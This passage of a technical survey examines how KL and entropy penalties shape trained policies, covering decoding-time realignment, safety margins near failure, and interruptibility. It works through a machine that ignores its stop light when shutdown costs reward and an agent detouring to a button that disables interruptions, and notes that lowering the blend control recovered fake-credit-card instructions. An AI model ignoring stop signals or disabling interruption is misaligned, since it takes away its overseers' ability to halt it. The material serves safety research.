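where $g$ is the behaviour's reward advantage in standard deviations and $\kappa\eta$ sets the speed of training. The log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all replies change about 25 times as fast as those of one found in 1%. A rare misbehaviour that the reward favours may therefore seem stable for a long time and then spread quickly. Using only measurements from before training, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A forecaster thus needs to know the reward as well as the base policy.

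### Changing the penalty after training

A designer who chooses the wrong $\beta$ normally has to train the model again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way around this. Lowering the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/\lambda$ raises the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the best policy to the power $\lambda$. That factor is proportional to the ratio of the trained policy to the base policy, so

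$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y)^{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the base policy, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the trained one. Values above 1 imitate a model trained with a weaker penalty. For the shop's support assistant, trained at $\beta=1$, setting $\lambda=0.5$ gives exactly the policy for $\beta=2$, and $\lambda=2$ gives the policy for $\beta=0.5$.

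No program can apply the formula to every possible reply, so Liu and colleagues approximate it one token at a time. They run both models, take a weighted average of the scores that each gives to the possible next tokens, and sample from the result. In the shop, where the false promise starts with "Sure" and the other replies start with "Sorry", this method produces the false promise 9.1% of the time at $\lambda=0.5$, compared with 9.4% under the exact formula.

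The approximation also worked well with real models. Liu and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts at several penalty strengths and compared them with blends of the base model and a single trained model. Another language model judged the summaries, and the blends and the retrained models had similar win rates, even for $\lambda$ as high as 10. Some settings of $\lambda$ above 1 beat the original trained model, so its penalty had probably been too strong. Blending doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, but a developer can use it to find a good penalty strength and then retrain once.

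In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to image generators. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the blended images and those from retrained models differed by about 0.0004 in their average score from a model of human preferences. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.0014. For $\lambda$ above 1, the images eventually showed artefacts like those of reward hacking. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) describes a similar control as a "slider" for users.

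Equal steps of the slider can change behaviour by very different amounts, even though the log-ratio of any two replies' probabilities changes linearly with $\lambda$. In the shop, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a false promise, and moving it from 0.5 to 1 adds 41. Offers of a repair rise from 29% to 37%, then fall to 27% at $\lambda=1$ and 1% at $\lambda=2$.

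Experiments show similar unevenness. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) put both policies in one network by adding a trainable layer and blending the outputs with and without it. When they used this to move a model between long and short reasoning, the length of its reasoning changed most around $\lambda=0.5$. They also trained chat models on human preferences, and the table shows the results for one with 7 billion parameters.

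| $\lambda$ | Win rate on hard prompts | Score for first reply (out of 10) | Score for follow-up reply (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 |

As $\lambda$ increased, the first replies got better, but the follow-ups eventually got much worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the training data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But a blend of two full models, one of them trained on the same data, scored 8.28 on follow-ups at $\lambda=2$, so the added layer probably contributed too. Whatever the cause, adjusting $\lambda$ changes everything that training changed, including side effects the user isn't measuring.

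A smooth average can also hide changes in individual cases. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) blended the weights of two programming models instead of their outputs, so its method is not a KL control. One model had learned from a reward that accepted slow programs, and the other from a stricter reward. Over a range of blend settings extending well beyond both models, the share of hard problems solved hardly changed, while the failures shifted smoothly from slow programs to wrong ones. But 47.2% of the hard problems were solved at some settings and not at others. Extreme settings produced unusable output.

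Blending outputs also can't recover behaviour that both original policies make very unlikely (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). Anyone who has both models can turn the control down as well as up. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at $\lambda=0$, said it didn't condone crime but offered a general overview at $\lambda=1/6$, and gave a warning at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=10$, the warning became incoherent.

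### Keeping a distance from failure

Designers may also want a policy to stay well inside known limits, so that a small disturbance doesn't push it over. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that entropy regularization can have this effect if the agent also incurs a large penalty for failing. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)) - p\,c_t\big)\Big],$$

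where $\alpha$, called the temperature, is the reward for each nat of entropy. In the simplest case, $c_t$ is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the size of the penalty.

An agent on a grid with a cliff along one edge can safely move in any of four directions from an open square, so its choice can have up to $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, of entropy. Next to the cliff, only three moves are safe, so the maximum is 1.10 nats. Each step along the edge therefore earns up to $0.29\,\alpha$ less reward. Squares two steps from the edge also become slightly less attractive, because some moves from there lead to the edge. As a result, the agent takes a longer path farther from the cliff, and a higher $\alpha$ increases the distance.

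Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature, a designer can make each action that leads to unavoidable failure as unlikely as they want by setting a large enough penalty. The probability never reaches zero, because an entropy-regularized policy gives every action some chance. But once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, always taking the policy's most likely action avoids failure from every state where failure is avoidable.

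The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and an environment without randomness. The penalty must also be large enough relative to the temperature, because at any fixed penalty, raising the temperature eventually makes the agent less safe. If the penalty applies only at the moment of failure, the required penalty can grow exponentially with the number of steps between the point of no return and the failure.

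Massiani and colleagues show the distance from the cliff and the resistance to disturbances only in experiments, because the theorem doesn't cover either. They trained one agent to lean a pendulum toward a 40-degree angle that it couldn't safely hold. At higher temperatures, the agent kept the pendulum more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to its actions, even though it had trained without disturbances. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust as the temperature rose, but it moved more slowly, and some versions learned to stand still.

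This margin depends on the uniform base policy that entropy regularization implies. Near the cliff, a uniform policy often steps off, so the agent has to depart from it to stay safe. The agent can reduce this KL divergence by keeping away from the edge. A careful base policy never steps off, so an agent can walk along the edge with zero KL divergence. A KL penalty toward careful people therefore preserves the distance they keep but doesn't add to it.

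The method requires designers to list the failures in advance, which many advocates of information limits hoped to avoid. Its safety margin also has a different cause from that of the bit-limited driving agents, which kept their distance from other cars to save information.

### A stop signal

Suppose a parcel-sorting machine should pause for one step whenever its stop light comes on, which happens once in 1,000 steps. The effects in this example follow from the formulas for the best policies, and no experiment has measured them.

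If the machine always pauses at the light and never otherwise, the mutual information between the light and its actions is

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits per step}.$$

An agent limited to 0.3 bits per step can use 26 times as much information as it needs to obey the stop light. But it will use those bits where they bring the most reward, which may not be in observing the light.

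Suppose the machine loses 1 point whenever it pauses without the light on, and 1 point for each nat of information it uses. How often it pauses for the light under the best policy depends on how many points it gains by doing so instead of continuing to work.

| Gain from pausing at the light | Share of stop signals obeyed |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 0% |
| 7 points | 42% |
| 8 points | 79% |
| 10 points | 97% |

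The threshold is about 6.5 points, the same as for the warehouse robot and the oil. Below it, the penalty on information makes the machine ignore a signal that it would otherwise obey. If the reward favours working through the light, the machine ignores the light even without the penalty.

A KL penalty causes trouble in a different way. If pausing at the light earns $R$ more than working, the best policy multiplies the base policy's odds of pausing there by $e^{R/\beta}$.

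The next table compares a base policy that almost never obeys with one that almost always does.

| Base policy obeys | KL divergence at the light if the machine always obeys | Obeys when $R=0$ | Obeys when $R=10\beta$ | Obeys when $R=-10\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million signals | 13.8 nats | 0.0001% | 2% | Almost never |
| 99.9% of signals | 0.001 nats | 99.9% | Almost always | 4% |

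With the disobedient base policy, even a large reward for pausing rarely makes the machine pause. The machine pauses without any reward for doing so if the base policy is obedient, because obeying then adds almost no KL divergence. But even with an obedient base policy, the machine disobeys 96% of the time if working through the light earns $10\beta$ more, as the last column shows.

Such a large advantage is plausible if obeying means shutting down for good. A machine with 1,000 steps left, each worth 0.01 points, would lose 10 points by obeying. If the light flashes only once, ignoring it adds a single divergence of 6.9 nats, and at $\beta=1$ the machine usually ignores it. If the light stays on and the base policy would obey at every step, each step the machine keeps working adds another 6.9 nats and gains only 0.01 points, so it obeys almost every time.

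This works only if the base policy still predicts obedience after the machine has ignored the light. A base policy that continues patterns, as Mixtral did with the silent teacher, may predict more disobedience, and continuing to disobey then adds little KL divergence.

A base policy that sees only the light and obeys it can also remove the penalty for using the light, since the KL penalty then applies only to information from the machine's other observations. *InfoBot* (2019) describes the opposite arrangement, with two cooperating agents, Alex and Bob. It penalizes Bob's influence on Alex's actions, so that Alex departs from habit only when necessary. If Bob were a human operator, this penalty would discourage Alex from obeying him.

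### Interruption and instruction-following in experiments

No published experiment seems to test how agents trained under either kind of limit respond to interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides a suitable test, in which an agent should neither seek nor avoid interruption. The agent moves through a small grid where one square interrupts it half the time. It can take a detour to a button that disables the interruptions, and the detour earns the most reward. If a base policy never used the button, a KL penalty would discourage the detour.

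The same paper reports that policy-gradient methods, which include most KL-penalized training of language models, are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Agents that ask for help when uncertain give people another chance to intervene, but only if the agents detect their uncertainty.

The closest experiments test whether language models follow instructions. They are weaker evidence about correction, because following an instruction about format or style doesn't usually require a model to give up reward. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) added a KL penalty while teaching models to follow instructions. On one dataset, the penalty raised the average score on standard language tasks from 45.5 to 49.3. On another, it cut a measure of instruction-following from 2.58 to 0.06. That drop resembles the example of the machine whose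 base policy never pauses, because the penalty pulled the model back toward a base that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, applied a KL penalty more selectively. They taught a 32-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using a particular language. An editor found the first place where the model broke the instruction and replaced the text there, usually a token or two. They then trained the model to make these replacements more likely, with a KL penalty only on the text between them. After training on a fixed set of corrections, the model followed 68.4% of instructions of types it hadn't trained on, compared with 2% before training and 30% after reinforcement learning that scored whole replies. These figures don't isolate the effect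 of the penalty, but they show that a model can learn to follow instructions it rarely followed before training, at least when the penalty doesn't apply to the corrections.

Staying close to the base model might also help a model keep its existing ability to follow instructions. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets during further training. The relationship was very strong on a simple image-labelling task, but later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks across several language models, training methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that models with a larger divergence lost more instruction-following ability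 on one dataset but often lost less on another, although each correlation used only six training runs.

Training models to reason doesn't seem to make them follow instructions better either. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found no improvement from supervised training or reinforcement learning on mathematics, except for a small gain in some models when the reward also covered the format of the answer.
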